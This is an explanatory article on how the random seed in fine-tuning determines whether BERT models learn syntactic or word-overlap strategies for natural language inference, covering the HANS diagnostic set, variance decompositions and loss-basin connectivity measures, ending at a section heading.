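# How the random seed decides which generalization strategy a fine-tuned language model learns

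## Fine-tuning, random seeds and the test of syntax

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large body of text and training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples for one task. Part of the procedure is random, and a number called the random seed determines that part. Two copies of a network fine-tuned from different seeds usually get almost the same score on an ordinary test. They may still have learned different strategies, and the difference shows up only on examples where those strategies give different answers.

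The best-studied case is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same data. The copies had nearly identical scores on the ordinary test, but their scores on a test of syntax varied widely. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the same 100 models form clusters separated by ridges of higher error, and that the clusters partly match different ways of handling sentence structure.

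### BERT and its classifier head

BERT's training has two stages. The first, pretraining, uses unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. In one exercise, the procedure picked 15 percent of the tokens (words and pieces of words) at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the text on both sides. In the other, the model received two passages and had to predict whether the second came after the first in the source. Pretraining produces a set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. BERT-base, the smaller version, which both of the studies above used, has 110 million of them.

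Fine-tuning adds a small classifier head to BERT. BERT places a special marker token in front of every input, and its 12 layers turn that marker into a list of 768 numbers that summarizes the whole input. The head is a grid of new weights with one row of 768 for each possible label. Multiplying the summary by the grid gives one score per label, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For a task with three labels, the head has 2,304 weights, about 0.002 percent of the model. Training then adjusts all the weights, including the pretrained ones.

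The random seed determines the initial weights of the head, which has no pretrained values, and the order of the training examples. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times, with a new head and a new shuffle each time, and kept the best model. McCoy and colleagues varied the same two things across their 100 copies and held everything else constant, including BERT's pretrained weights. One complete fine-tuning from one seed is a *run*.

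Both sources of randomness affect training from the first step. The training algorithm updates the weights after every small batch of examples, so two runs with different example orders get different first updates. The error signal reaches BERT's own layers only through the head, so a different random head causes the same pretrained weights to be updated in a different direction.

### Natural language inference and MNLI

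In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise implies the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* otherwise. For example, one pair in the standard training set has the premise "Finally she turned back to him", the hypothesis "She turned to him" and the label entailment.

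That training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of written and spoken American English, including fiction, travel guides, government documents and telephone calls. For each premise, a crowdworker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. This method makes the three labels equally common, and nearly every hypothesis is something a person thought of when asked for a true, possible or false statement.

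The training portion holds 392,702 pairs from five of the ten genres. The "matched" evaluation sets contain new pairs from those five genres, and the "mismatched" sets contain pairs from the other five. BERT-base is only slightly less accurate on the new genres. Devlin and colleagues report 84.6 percent accuracy on the matched test set and 83.4 percent on the mismatched one. But crowdworkers wrote the training data and both kinds of evaluation set under nearly the same instructions, so all of them contain similar kinds of sentence pair. A test made in the same way as the training data is called *in-distribution*. McCoy and colleagues evaluated their 100 runs on the matched development set, which has 9,815 pairs not used in training.

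### The standard recipe

The recipe hardly varies across this literature. Juneja and colleagues list its settings for the models that they trained themselves on a different task, recognising duplicate questions, and state that the MNLI runs used the same recommended defaults:

- three epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data;
- batches of 32 examples;
- a learning rate, which scales the size of each correction, of 2 × 10⁻⁵;
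- a warm-up over the first 10 percent of training, during which the learning rate climbs from zero to that value before it declines steadily again.

With these settings, an epoch on MNLI's 392,702 pairs takes about 12,270 steps at 32 pairs per step. A run of three epochs therefore takes roughly 36,800 steps, and the warm-up covers the first 3,700 or so. Because of the warm-up, the first updates, made while the head is still close to random, are very small. Fine-tuning takes little compute by the standards of the field. Devlin and colleagues report that it takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips or a few hours on an ordinary graphics processor, so researchers can repeat it a hundred times.

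### HANS, a test of syntax

A good MNLI score doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. In the example above, every word of "She turned to him" also occurs in the premise, so a model could label the pair correctly either by understanding both sentences or just by noticing the shared words. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to distinguish these two possibilities. HANS is a *diagnostic set*, a test designed so that a model relying on a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. It targets three shortcuts, each of which leads a model to answer "entailment" whenever it finds a certain superficial pattern.

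| Heuristic | Answers "entailment" whenever | A pair where it is right | A pair where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words occur in the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor. → The banker saw the actor. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
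| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete syntactic part of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The three heuristics are nested, since every complete syntactic part of a sentence is also an unbroken stretch of it, and every unbroken stretch consists of words from the sentence. Lexical overlap ignores word order, so a model that treats a sentence as a bag of words can apply it. The constituent heuristic is an equally unreliable rule of inference, but applying it requires some knowledge of how a sentence divides into clauses and phrases, so a model that relies on it may know more syntax than one that does not.

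HANS consists of 30,000 generated sentence pairs, 10,000 for each heuristic. Each heuristic has five kinds of example where the shortcut is right and five where it is wrong, with 1,000 pairs of each kind. The categories do not overlap, so no lexical-overlap pair also counts as a subsequence or constituent pair. The vocabulary is chosen so that any of the people mentioned could plausibly do any of the things described, because a pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" would allow a model to answer from knowledge of students and books. Every verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each grammatical pattern that the examples need.

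HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral is often unclear for its sentence pairs. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor helped the judge, which points to neutral, but a listener would normally take it to suggest that the actor did not, which points to contradiction. To score a three-way model, McCoy and colleagues in the HANS paper take its highest-scoring label and count both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. They also tried adding the contradiction and neutral probabilities before choosing a label, but this made little difference because the models almost always put more than half of the probability on a single label.

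The two halves of HANS need separate scores because a model that always follows a shortcut gets 100 percent on the entailed half and zero on the non-entailed half, which averages to 50 percent, the same as guessing. Most of the later work therefore reports accuracy on the non-entailed half, especially on its 5,000 lexical-overlap pairs. Accuracy on these pairs is called *HANS-LO accuracy*, and a higher value means less reliance on lexical overlap.

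People find HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors follow a different pattern from the models' errors. In the HANS paper, 95 crowdworkers averaged 76 percent on a sample, and three linguists averaged 97 percent. The crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75 percent) and non-entailed ones (77 percent), so the shortcuts do not explain their mistakes. The paper's four models, including a single fine-tuned BERT, were nearly perfect on entailed pairs but in most cases scored below 10 percent on non-entailed ones.

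### Why a shortcut pays on MNLI

The explanation lies mostly in what the crowdworkers wrote. McCoy and colleagues searched MNLI's training set for pairs to which the lexical-overlap heuristic applies and found that it gives the right answer for 2,158 and the wrong answer for 261. For the constituent heuristic, the counts are 1,004 and 58. People asked to write a false or merely possible statement rarely do so by rearranging the words of the premise, and the HANS paper conjectures that any inference dataset collected in this way would have the same imbalance.

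Even the 261 counterexamples are weaker evidence than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears, while still relying on the first.

The difference barely affects scores on the ordinary test. The counterexamples make up about one training pair in 1,500. If they are equally rare in the matched development set, it contains six or seven of them, and a model that fails on every one loses less than a tenth of a percentage point. The shortcut also cannot explain a score of 84 percent, since fewer than 1 percent of MNLI pairs have complete overlap and a model must handle the rest by other means. HANS measures how a model behaves on a kind of pair that is rare in its training data but makes up the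 entire HANS test.

On balance, the evidence favours the view that BERT can represent the syntactic structure HANS tests, but that training on MNLI does little to make it use that structure. The HANS paper cites earlier work in which the same pretrained BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subjects from objects. Yet the paper's single fine-tuned BERT scored zero on pairs that swap subject and object. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, an increase of about 8 percent, BERT did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed about the same (84.4 percent against 84.1). When they withheld some kinds of example from the additions, however, BERT sometimes fell back on a shortcut for exactly those kinds. Training data like MNLI are compatible with several strategies, so something else, such as the seed, could determine which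 one a model learns.

### The loss surface and its basins

Researchers often describe this situation geometrically. The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are on a given set of examples, and training tries to lower it. If every possible setting of BERT's 110 million weights is a location on a map, and the loss at that setting is the height of the ground, the resulting landscape is the *loss surface*. Each training step moves the weights a short way downhill, but it estimates the slope from only 32 examples, so the path wanders. Fine-tuning runs of the same BERT start from almost the same spot, since they differ only in the 2,304 weights of the head, and the order of the examples then leads them along different paths.

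A *basin* is a region of low loss in which the loss does not rise appreciably along a straight line between any two models. Two runs may end at different points in one basin, or in separate basins with equally low loss but higher loss between them. Earlier work, almost all of it on image classifiers, had suggested that runs from a shared pretrained model end up in one basin. Juneja and colleagues tested whether the same holds for text.

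In the 100-run study, McCoy and colleagues conjectured that identical recipes produce different strategies because the loss surface has many low points that a network without strong built-in biases is equally likely to reach. The head's starting weights and the order of the examples would then be enough to determine where a run ends. The study did not examine the loss surface itself, and the conjecture needs evidence that runs with different strategies end at different low points separated by a barrier of higher loss.

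The other question is when the outcome becomes fixed during the roughly 36,800 training steps. Juneja and colleagues claim that basins trap some runs, which become increasingly disconnected from the others as training continues. If they are right, longer training will not correct a run that has settled on a shortcut, and it may be possible to recognise such a run long before it finishes.

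## How far runs differ on syntactic tests

The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the matched MNLI development set. On HANS-LO, the 5,000 HANS pairs where lexical overlap suggests the wrong answer, the same models scored from 5 to 55 percent. This spread could mean that the models learned different things, but it could also come from a few runs whose training broke down or from chance in the choice of test questions.

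### Agreement on MNLI

The runs agreed on most individual examples as well as on overall accuracy. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the 9,815 development pairs. If two models with 84 percent accuracy made unrelated mistakes, they would agree on at most about 73 percent. All 100 runs labelled 6,526 pairs correctly and 526 incorrectly. On the remaining 28 percent, some runs were right and others wrong.

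Some of the 526 pairs are arguably mislabeled. Others require counting or world knowledge. For example, one premise divides load time into two components, but its hypothesis claims three. A few have high word overlap and a label other than entailment, which McCoy and colleagues take as a further sign of the lexical-overlap heuristic.

On average, two runs still disagreed on about 680 development pairs. These disagreements nearly cancel out in the total, since the best and worst runs differ by only about 120 correct answers. Accuracy therefore doesn't capture all the variation between runs even on MNLI, though it misses far less than on HANS.

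### The 30 subcases of HANS

The runs scored similarly on most of HANS's 30 subcases. On 14 of the 15 subcases where the correct label is "entailment", average accuracy was 96 percent or higher. The exception was lexical-overlap pairs with a conjunction, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" followed by "The secretaries saw the actors", where runs scored between 72 and 92 percent.

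Accuracy varies most in four of the five non-entailed lexical-overlap subcases and in one constituent subcase. The table gives accuracy in percent across the 100 runs.

| Non-entailed subcase | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
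| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All five above (HANS-LO) | | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| Clause after "unless" or a similar word (constituent) | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. | 14 | 70 | 41 | 12 |

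Guessing would give 50 percent, so even the best runs are only modestly better than chance on these constructions, and the average run is worse.

Almost every run failed on six subcases, with no score above 13 percent. One tests passives, and three use premises whose opening words suggest a reading that the rest of the sentence rules out. For example, "The managers heard the secretary resigned" does not entail that the managers heard the secretary. The last two test clauses joined by "or" and main clauses that follow an "unless" clause. The remaining four subcases fall in between. Accuracy on pairs like "The managers near the scientist shouted" followed by "The scientist shouted", for example, ranged from 0 to 35 percent, with a mean of 12. The seed therefore had no effect on some shortcuts, such as treating a passive sentence as if it were active, which all 100 runs did. The runs differed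 mainly in how often they avoided relying on word overlap alone.

The published ranges also show that the same runs do well or badly across constructions. The lowest score on each of the five lexical-overlap subcases averages 5 percent, and the worst single run also scored 5 percent on all five together. The highest scores average 57 percent, and the best single run scored 55. These figures could hardly match so closely unless the worst run on one construction was close to the worst on the others, and likewise for the best. The standard deviation for the whole category is 12 points, close to the 13 expected if a run's scores on different constructions were perfectly correlated and well above the 6 or so expected if they were unrelated.

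Every run labelled at least 93 percent of the *entailed* lexical-overlap pairs correctly, including the run that scored 55 percent on the non-entailed ones. That run must therefore be telling the two kinds of pair apart to some extent. A general bias against answering "entailment" would also raise all of the non-entailed scores together, but it would lower accuracy on the entailed pairs.

Researchers had seen similar variation before in small networks trained on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which 50 copies of a network all scored above 99 percent on a symbol-replacement task but ranged from near 0 to over 90 percent on a changed version. The designers of those tasks had deliberately left certain examples out of the training data. The variation also appears with MNLI, which is ordinary text that nobody designed to be ambiguous.

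### Why 5,000 answers vary like 14

Suppose that each run answered every HANS-LO item independently, with a 28 percent chance of being right. The standard deviation of its score would then be

√(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000) ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percentage points. That is an upper limit for independent answers, because items that nearly every run gets right or wrong contribute less variation than items at the average rate. Two runs would rarely differ by more than 2 points. The observed standard deviation is 12 points, about 19 times as large.

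The assumption of independence must therefore be wrong. If the answers to any two items have a correlation *r* across runs, the variance of the score becomes

(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000) × (1 + 4,999*r*).

Setting this equal to the observed variance of 0.12² gives *r* ≈ 0.07. This weak correlation is enough to produce the observed spread because the formula multiplies it by 4,999. A score on these 5,000 items varies from run to run as much as a score on about 14 unrelated items would.

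Much of this correlation comes from how HANS was built. A program generated the pairs by filling a small number of sentence templates with different nouns and verbs. "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor" poses the same problem as "The senators mentioned the artist" followed by "The artist mentioned the senators". A model that tracks subjects and objects gets both right, whereas comparing only the words leads to the wrong answer on both. One difference in what two runs have learned can therefore change hundreds of answers.

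### Instability in other test sets

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, examined this correlation directly. They trained eight inference models with ten seeds each, on MNLI combined with SNLI, an earlier inference corpus. They then tested every model on three ordinary test sets and twelve diagnostic ones, including HANS. For each set they split the variance of accuracy across seeds into two parts:

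Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

Here N is the number of examples, Cᵢ is 1 if a run gets example *i* right and 0 otherwise, and the second sum covers every pair of different examples. The first part is the variation that would remain if the answers varied independently, and the second is the variation from answers that change together.

| BERT-base, standard deviation in points | Total | Independent part | Covariance part |
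|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Number reasoning, natural text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Number reasoning, generated text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

The independent part makes up more than half of the variance on MNLI but less than half a percent on HANS. Zhou and colleagues also plotted a grid of the correlations between HANS examples, ordered by template, and found clear blocks of examples from the same template that changed together. Of the two number-reasoning sets, the generated one is far less stable than the one taken from real sources, which suggests the same cause.

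Zhou and colleagues' HANS figure of 1.51 points can't be compared directly with McCoy and colleagues' 12, because it covers accuracy over all 30,000 pairs. HANS-LO makes up a sixth of those pairs, so a standard deviation of 12 points there adds only about 2 points to the overall standard deviation. Anyone who reads only the overall HANS score will miss most of the difference between runs.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether better checkpoint selection could remove the instability. They used 80 percent of each diagnostic set to choose the best checkpoint in each run, a more generous procedure than usual. Average accuracy on the remaining HANS pairs rose from 61.6 to 64.3 percent, but the standard deviation hardly changed (1.57 points against 1.51). They concluded that the differences between seeds are probably intrinsic to current models and that simple changes to the data or the model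 are unlikely to remove them.

In the short term, they advise running several seeds and reporting the two parts of the variance separately. The independent part measures how steadily a model answers a single question. A large covariance part means many examples look alike to the model, which may be using some pattern they share. In the longer term, they recommend test sets with more varied sentences and models better suited to learning structure.

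The use of templates explains why 5,000 items carry so little independent information, but it does not fully explain the variation between runs. Runs that fail on swapped subjects and objects also tend to fail on relative clauses, which come from other templates. A tendency to rely on word overlap would explain both failures.

### Failed runs

Some BERT runs fail to learn their task, and a study that included them would find wide variation for a less interesting reason. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, 2,100 times on four tasks, pairing each of a set of starting heads with each of a set of data orders. On the three smaller datasets, some runs performed about as well as always guessing the most common label. On two of these, the scores from some seeds formed two peaks, one for the failed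 runs and one for the rest. The head and the data order contributed about equally to the spread in scores. On a paraphrase task, varying either one alone produced almost the same standard deviation as varying both.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced these failures to the start of training. They count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no better than always choosing the most common label. In failed runs, the loss stays near 0.69 throughout training, which is the loss from giving two labels equal probability. The gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, shrink to nearly zero in the lower layers, so only the top layers change much.

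Runs differ partly because the original BERT recipe left out the "bias correction" in Adam, the standard training algorithm. The correction shrinks early steps, to about a third of their size at the first step and 15 percent at the tenth. Without it, these steps are too large. When Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs instead of 3, the standard deviation of scores over 25 seeds fell from 3.9 to 0.8 points on the paraphrase task and from 25.6 to 1.8 on a test of grammaticality.

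This explanation does not fit the 100 MNLI runs. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base, the version McCoy and colleagues used. More directly, a failed run would score far below 84 percent on MNLI, and none of the 100 did.

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the loss over the plane through the pretrained model, a failed run and a successful one, and found a barrier between the two fine-tuned models. A barrier alone is therefore not enough to show that two runs use different strategies, since one may have learned nothing. Both runs also need to perform well on the ordinary test.

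Mosbach and colleagues found that, even after excluding failed runs, runs with almost the same training loss differed on held-out data. They attribute the remaining differences to generalization. Their main example is RTE, an entailment task with only 278 development pairs. At their recipe's average accuracy of 67 percent, independent errors on that many pairs could produce a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.7, which alone cannot show whether some runs are really better than others.

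### Noise in the test set

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, developed a way to tell whether a seed that does well on one test set has produced a better model. If it has, the model should also beat the average on a second set drawn from the same source. If the model only happened to get a few more questions right on the first set, its advantage will vanish.

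Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, the paraphrase task from the experiments above. For BERT-base, the 15 percent of runs with the highest validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. For BERT-large, a good validation score did predict a good test score.

He also derived an estimate of the variance that would remain on an unlimited supply of test examples:

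(n / (n − 1)) × [Var(test error) − (1/n²) Σ Var(error on example *i*)]

The subtracted term is the independent part of Zhou and colleagues' decomposition, so the estimate keeps only the variation that examples share. For BERT-base on MRPC, the standard deviation between runs was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points of it reflected real differences between runs. For BERT-large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Running BERT-large many times and keeping the best model is therefore worthwhile on this task, but doing the same with BERT-base mostly selects lucky runs.

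The same subtraction barely changes the spread on HANS-LO. Independent errors account for at most 0.4 squared points of the variance of 144 squared points, so the standard deviation stays at 12 points. A run that scored 5 percent would score about 5 percent again on 5,000 new pairs from the same templates. The runs therefore do differ on the kinds of sentence in HANS, but this doesn't show how they would compare on high-overlap sentences that people write naturally.

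Jordan found a weaker version of the same pattern in vision. He trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set and 0.257 points on the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. He says he does not know why variation between runs grows when the test data differ from the training data. The growth is much smaller than for BERT, perhaps because HANS isolates pairs on which one shortcut decides the answer.

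### Larger models and the pretraining seed

McCoy and colleagues conjectured that runs would differ even more if each started from a separately pretrained BERT. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) provides a test. It fine-tuned five BERT-large models, which differed only in their pretraining seed, 20 times each on MNLI. All 100 resulting models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the matched test set, so no run failed, but their HANS scores again varied much more.

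The pretraining seed made a difference on HANS. The F statistic, which compares variation between the five pretrained models with variation among fine-tuning runs of the same model, was 4.95, where a value near 1 would mean no difference. With 20 runs per pretrained model, this implies that pretraining explains roughly a sixth of the variance and fine-tuning the rest, though five pretrained models are too few to make the estimate precise. The proportions can also differ for other behaviours. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which repeated BERT's pretraining with different seeds, the pretraining seed explained most of the variation in a measure of gender bias in pronoun resolution.

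In the experiment with five pretrained models, accuracy on the ordinary test, MNLI, also did not predict accuracy on HANS. Across the 100 fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. A developer who picks the seed with the best MNLI score therefore has no reason to expect a model that handles syntax better.

### The conjecture about local minima

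McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many equally attractive low points, or local minima, in the loss surface. Which one a run reaches would then be essentially arbitrary. They contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences and still arrive at much the same grammar. They suggest using models with stronger built-in biases toward some solutions over others, and training data that cover more kinds of sentence, so that fewer of the minima correspond to solutions that ignore syntax.

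Their study did not test this explanation. The spread of scores from 5 to 55 percent could also arise if all the runs ended in one wide, nearly flat region, where models with different HANS scores have about the same training loss. This is a serious possibility because, in Zhou and colleagues' training curves, HANS accuracy fluctuated while MNLI accuracy stayed smooth. Averaging the weights of two finished runs could help distinguish the two explanations. The averaged model's loss should be about as low as theirs if the runs share a flat region, and higher if they occupy separate low points.

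## Measuring whether two runs lie in the same basin

Averaging the weights of two finished runs tests only the midpoint between them. Juneja and colleagues tested points along the whole straight line between the two runs, for every pair among the 100 MNLI runs of McCoy and colleagues. They used the rise in loss along each line to calculate how strongly the two runs are separated, then grouped the runs by these separations. The grouping uses only MNLI loss, so HANS scores don't affect it.

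### Interpolating between two runs

All the runs have the same architecture, so every weight in one run has a counterpart in any other. *Linear interpolation* mixes the two values in the same proportion for every weight:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the complete lists of weights of runs A and B, and α goes from 0 (run B) to 1 (run A). A weight that is 0.20 in A and 0.30 in B becomes 0.23 at α = 0.7. Each value of α between 0 and 1 gives a network that no training run produced, but researchers can test it like any other.

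Juneja and colleagues moved α in steps of one tenth, which gives nine mixed models between each pair of runs. For each pair, they drew 512 random examples and used them to measure the loss of every model on the line. In the main analysis, the examples came from the matched MNLI development set. The 100 runs form 4,950 pairs, so there were 44,550 mixed models to test. The computation took 114 GPU-hours, compared with about 500 for fine-tuning 100 models on the duplicate-question task.

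Accuracy measured on only 512 examples has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is more than the 1.2-point range in accuracy across all 100 runs on MNLI. The loss curves are steadier than this suggests because all the models on a line are evaluated on the same examples, so an unusually hard example tends to raise the loss of all of them.

### Barrier height and convexity gap

The *barrier height* is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at its two ends:

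BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)) ]

L is the loss, and the second part of the formula is the value the loss would have at α if it changed linearly from one end to the other. The excess over that value is zero at both ends, so the barrier height is never negative.

Some researchers instead subtract the plain average of the two end losses at every point. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), a study of merging separately trained image classifiers, used this definition. The two definitions agree when the end losses are equal. But if the loss climbs steadily from 0.40 to 0.50, its highest point is 0.05 above the average of 0.45, so the second definition gives a barrier of 0.05 even though the loss only slopes upward.

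Barrier height can understate a ridge between two runs because it compares the losses along the line only with those of the two finished runs. Suppose the losses at five equally spaced points, including both ends, are 0.50, 0.40, 0.52, 0.42 and 0.50. The barrier height is only 0.02, because the highest loss is 0.52 and both runs have a loss of 0.50. But the ridge in the middle is 0.11 higher than the average of the low points on either side of it, which is 0.41.

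The *convexity gap* captures this ridge. It is the largest barrier height on any sub-segment of the line:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

γ and β, which lie between 0 and 1, set the two ends of the sub-segment. In the example, the sub-segment from the second point to the fourth gives the largest value, so the convexity gap is 0.11. Juneja and colleagues wanted to know whether two runs connect to the same low-loss points, and 0.11 is the more useful number for that purpose.

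Some experiments have found curves of this shape. Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, fine-tuned five BERTs from different pretraining seeds and interpolated between them. On several tasks, the loss was lower than that of either original model at about 15 and 85 percent of the way along the line. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. Mixing in a tenth of a second model raised accuracy by 0.18 points on average, but accuracy fell towards the middle of the line. The gain appeared only after they matched up the neurons of the two models, a step explained below.

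Juneja and colleagues also tried measuring the area under the loss curve after subtracting the curve's lowest value from every point. The following table applies all four measures to made-up curves of five points each.

| Losses along the line | Barrier height | Barrier above the plain average | Convexity gap | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.52, 0.42, 0.50 (two dips and a ridge) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.060 |
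| 0.40, 0.45, 0.51, 0.45, 0.40 (a ridge) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.053 |
| 0.50, 0.42, 0.40, 0.42, 0.50 (a bowl) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 0.40, 0.425, 0.45, 0.475, 0.50 (a slope) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 |

The bowl is the clearest case of two runs in one basin, since both can move downhill to the same point. But its area is more than half the ridge's, so area reflects other features of the curve as well as how separated the runs are.

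The convexity gap is more sensitive to noise than barrier height. On a line of eleven points, the gap is the largest excess among all 165 ways to choose two ends and a point between them, while barrier height is the largest of only nine. Random errors in the measured losses therefore produce a small positive gap even on a flat line. Testing only eleven points can also make the measured gap too small, because a narrow ridge can fall between two of them. Noise matters most when setting a cut-off below which two models count as linearly connected. According to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024), researchers typically set that cut-off at the expected sampling noise. Juneja and colleagues avoided choosing a cut-off by using the sizes of the gaps directly.

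### Convex basins

The convexity gap describes a pair of models, whereas a basin is a region that can hold many. Juneja and colleagues define an *ε-convex basin* as a convex set S, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, in which every mixture satisfies

L(Σ αₖwₖ) ≤ ε + Σ αₖL(wₖ)

for any points w₁, …, wₙ in S and any non-negative shares α₁, …, αₙ that add up to 1. In words, the loss of a mixture may exceed the same mixture of the separate losses by at most ε. With ε = 0, the loss is convex throughout the region, so it has no ridges at all. A group of trained runs forms such a basin if the condition holds for the set of all their mixtures.

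Any two models in an ε-convex basin S have a convexity gap of at most ε. S is convex, so it contains the line between the two models, including both ends of any sub-segment of that line. Applying the basin's defining inequality to those two ends shows that the loss between them exceeds the straight-line average by at most ε, so the sub-segment's barrier height is at most ε. The convexity gap is the largest barrier height of any sub-segment, so it is also at most ε.

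A gap larger than ε rules out a shared ε-convex basin, but small gaps between all the pairs in a group do not establish one, because the definition also covers mixtures of three or more models, which pairwise comparison does not test. Suppose mixing three models in shares a, b and c gives a loss of 0.40 + 5.4abc. On the line between any two of them, the third share is zero and the loss stays at 0.40, so every convexity gap is zero. With equal shares, abc is 1/27 and the loss is 0.60.

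Juneja and colleagues mapped the loss over planes that each pass through three BERT runs. The loss was higher in the middle even when all three runs had high HANS-LO accuracy or all three had low accuracy. This raised area was larger when the plane contained both kinds of run. A "basin" found from convexity gaps is therefore a group of runs that connect well in pairs, but the average of many of its members could still have a higher loss than any of them.

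Two models that each connect to a third may also not connect to each other. In an L-shaped valley, a model at the corner connects to models at both ends, but the straight line between the ends crosses a region of higher loss. Juneja and colleagues call the convexity gap a distance metric, but it does not satisfy the triangle inequality, which requires the distance between two points to be no greater than the distance through a third.

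### From pairs to clusters

The calculations produce a 100-by-100 table of the gaps between every pair of runs. Juneja and colleagues first displayed it as a heatmap, with the runs ordered by HANS-LO accuracy so that groups of well-connected runs appear as blocks. They then applied *spectral clustering*, which treats the runs as a network where a small gap means a strong link. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links to give each run a few coordinates, so that strongly linked runs end up close together, and then groups the runs by those coordinates. Not every pair in a group needs a strong link, so the method can put the two ends of an L-shaped valley together if enough runs lie between them.

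The paper gives few details of these steps, such as how the gaps become link strengths. Also, a clustering algorithm set to find two groups will return two whether or not the data contain them. The same analysis returned two groups for fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with longer pretraining, although their heatmap had no clear blocks. The BERT heatmap does have visible blocks, which are better evidence that the groups are real than the clustering output alone.

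Each run also gets a continuous score, its distance from the centre of one cluster minus its distance from the centre of the other, measured in the new coordinates. A score near zero means the run lies near the boundary between the clusters. Juneja and colleagues found that this score predicted HANS-LO accuracy much better than the sharpness of the minimum did.

Sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises around a finished run, might also explain the barriers, since runs that rely on lexical overlap could simply sit in narrower dips in the loss. To measure it, Juneja and colleagues let every weight move within a tiny range and searched for the largest loss they could reach, using 8,192 training steps that aimed to raise the loss.

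Two variations test how much the result depends on the measurement. With 256 examples per pair instead of 512, every run stayed in the same cluster, but the correlation between the score and HANS-LO accuracy weakened to −0.65. (The sign depends only on which centre is subtracted from the other.) The relation with HANS-LO accuracy was also strong when the gaps were calculated from the loss on MNLI's training examples.

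### Does the gap only restate distance?

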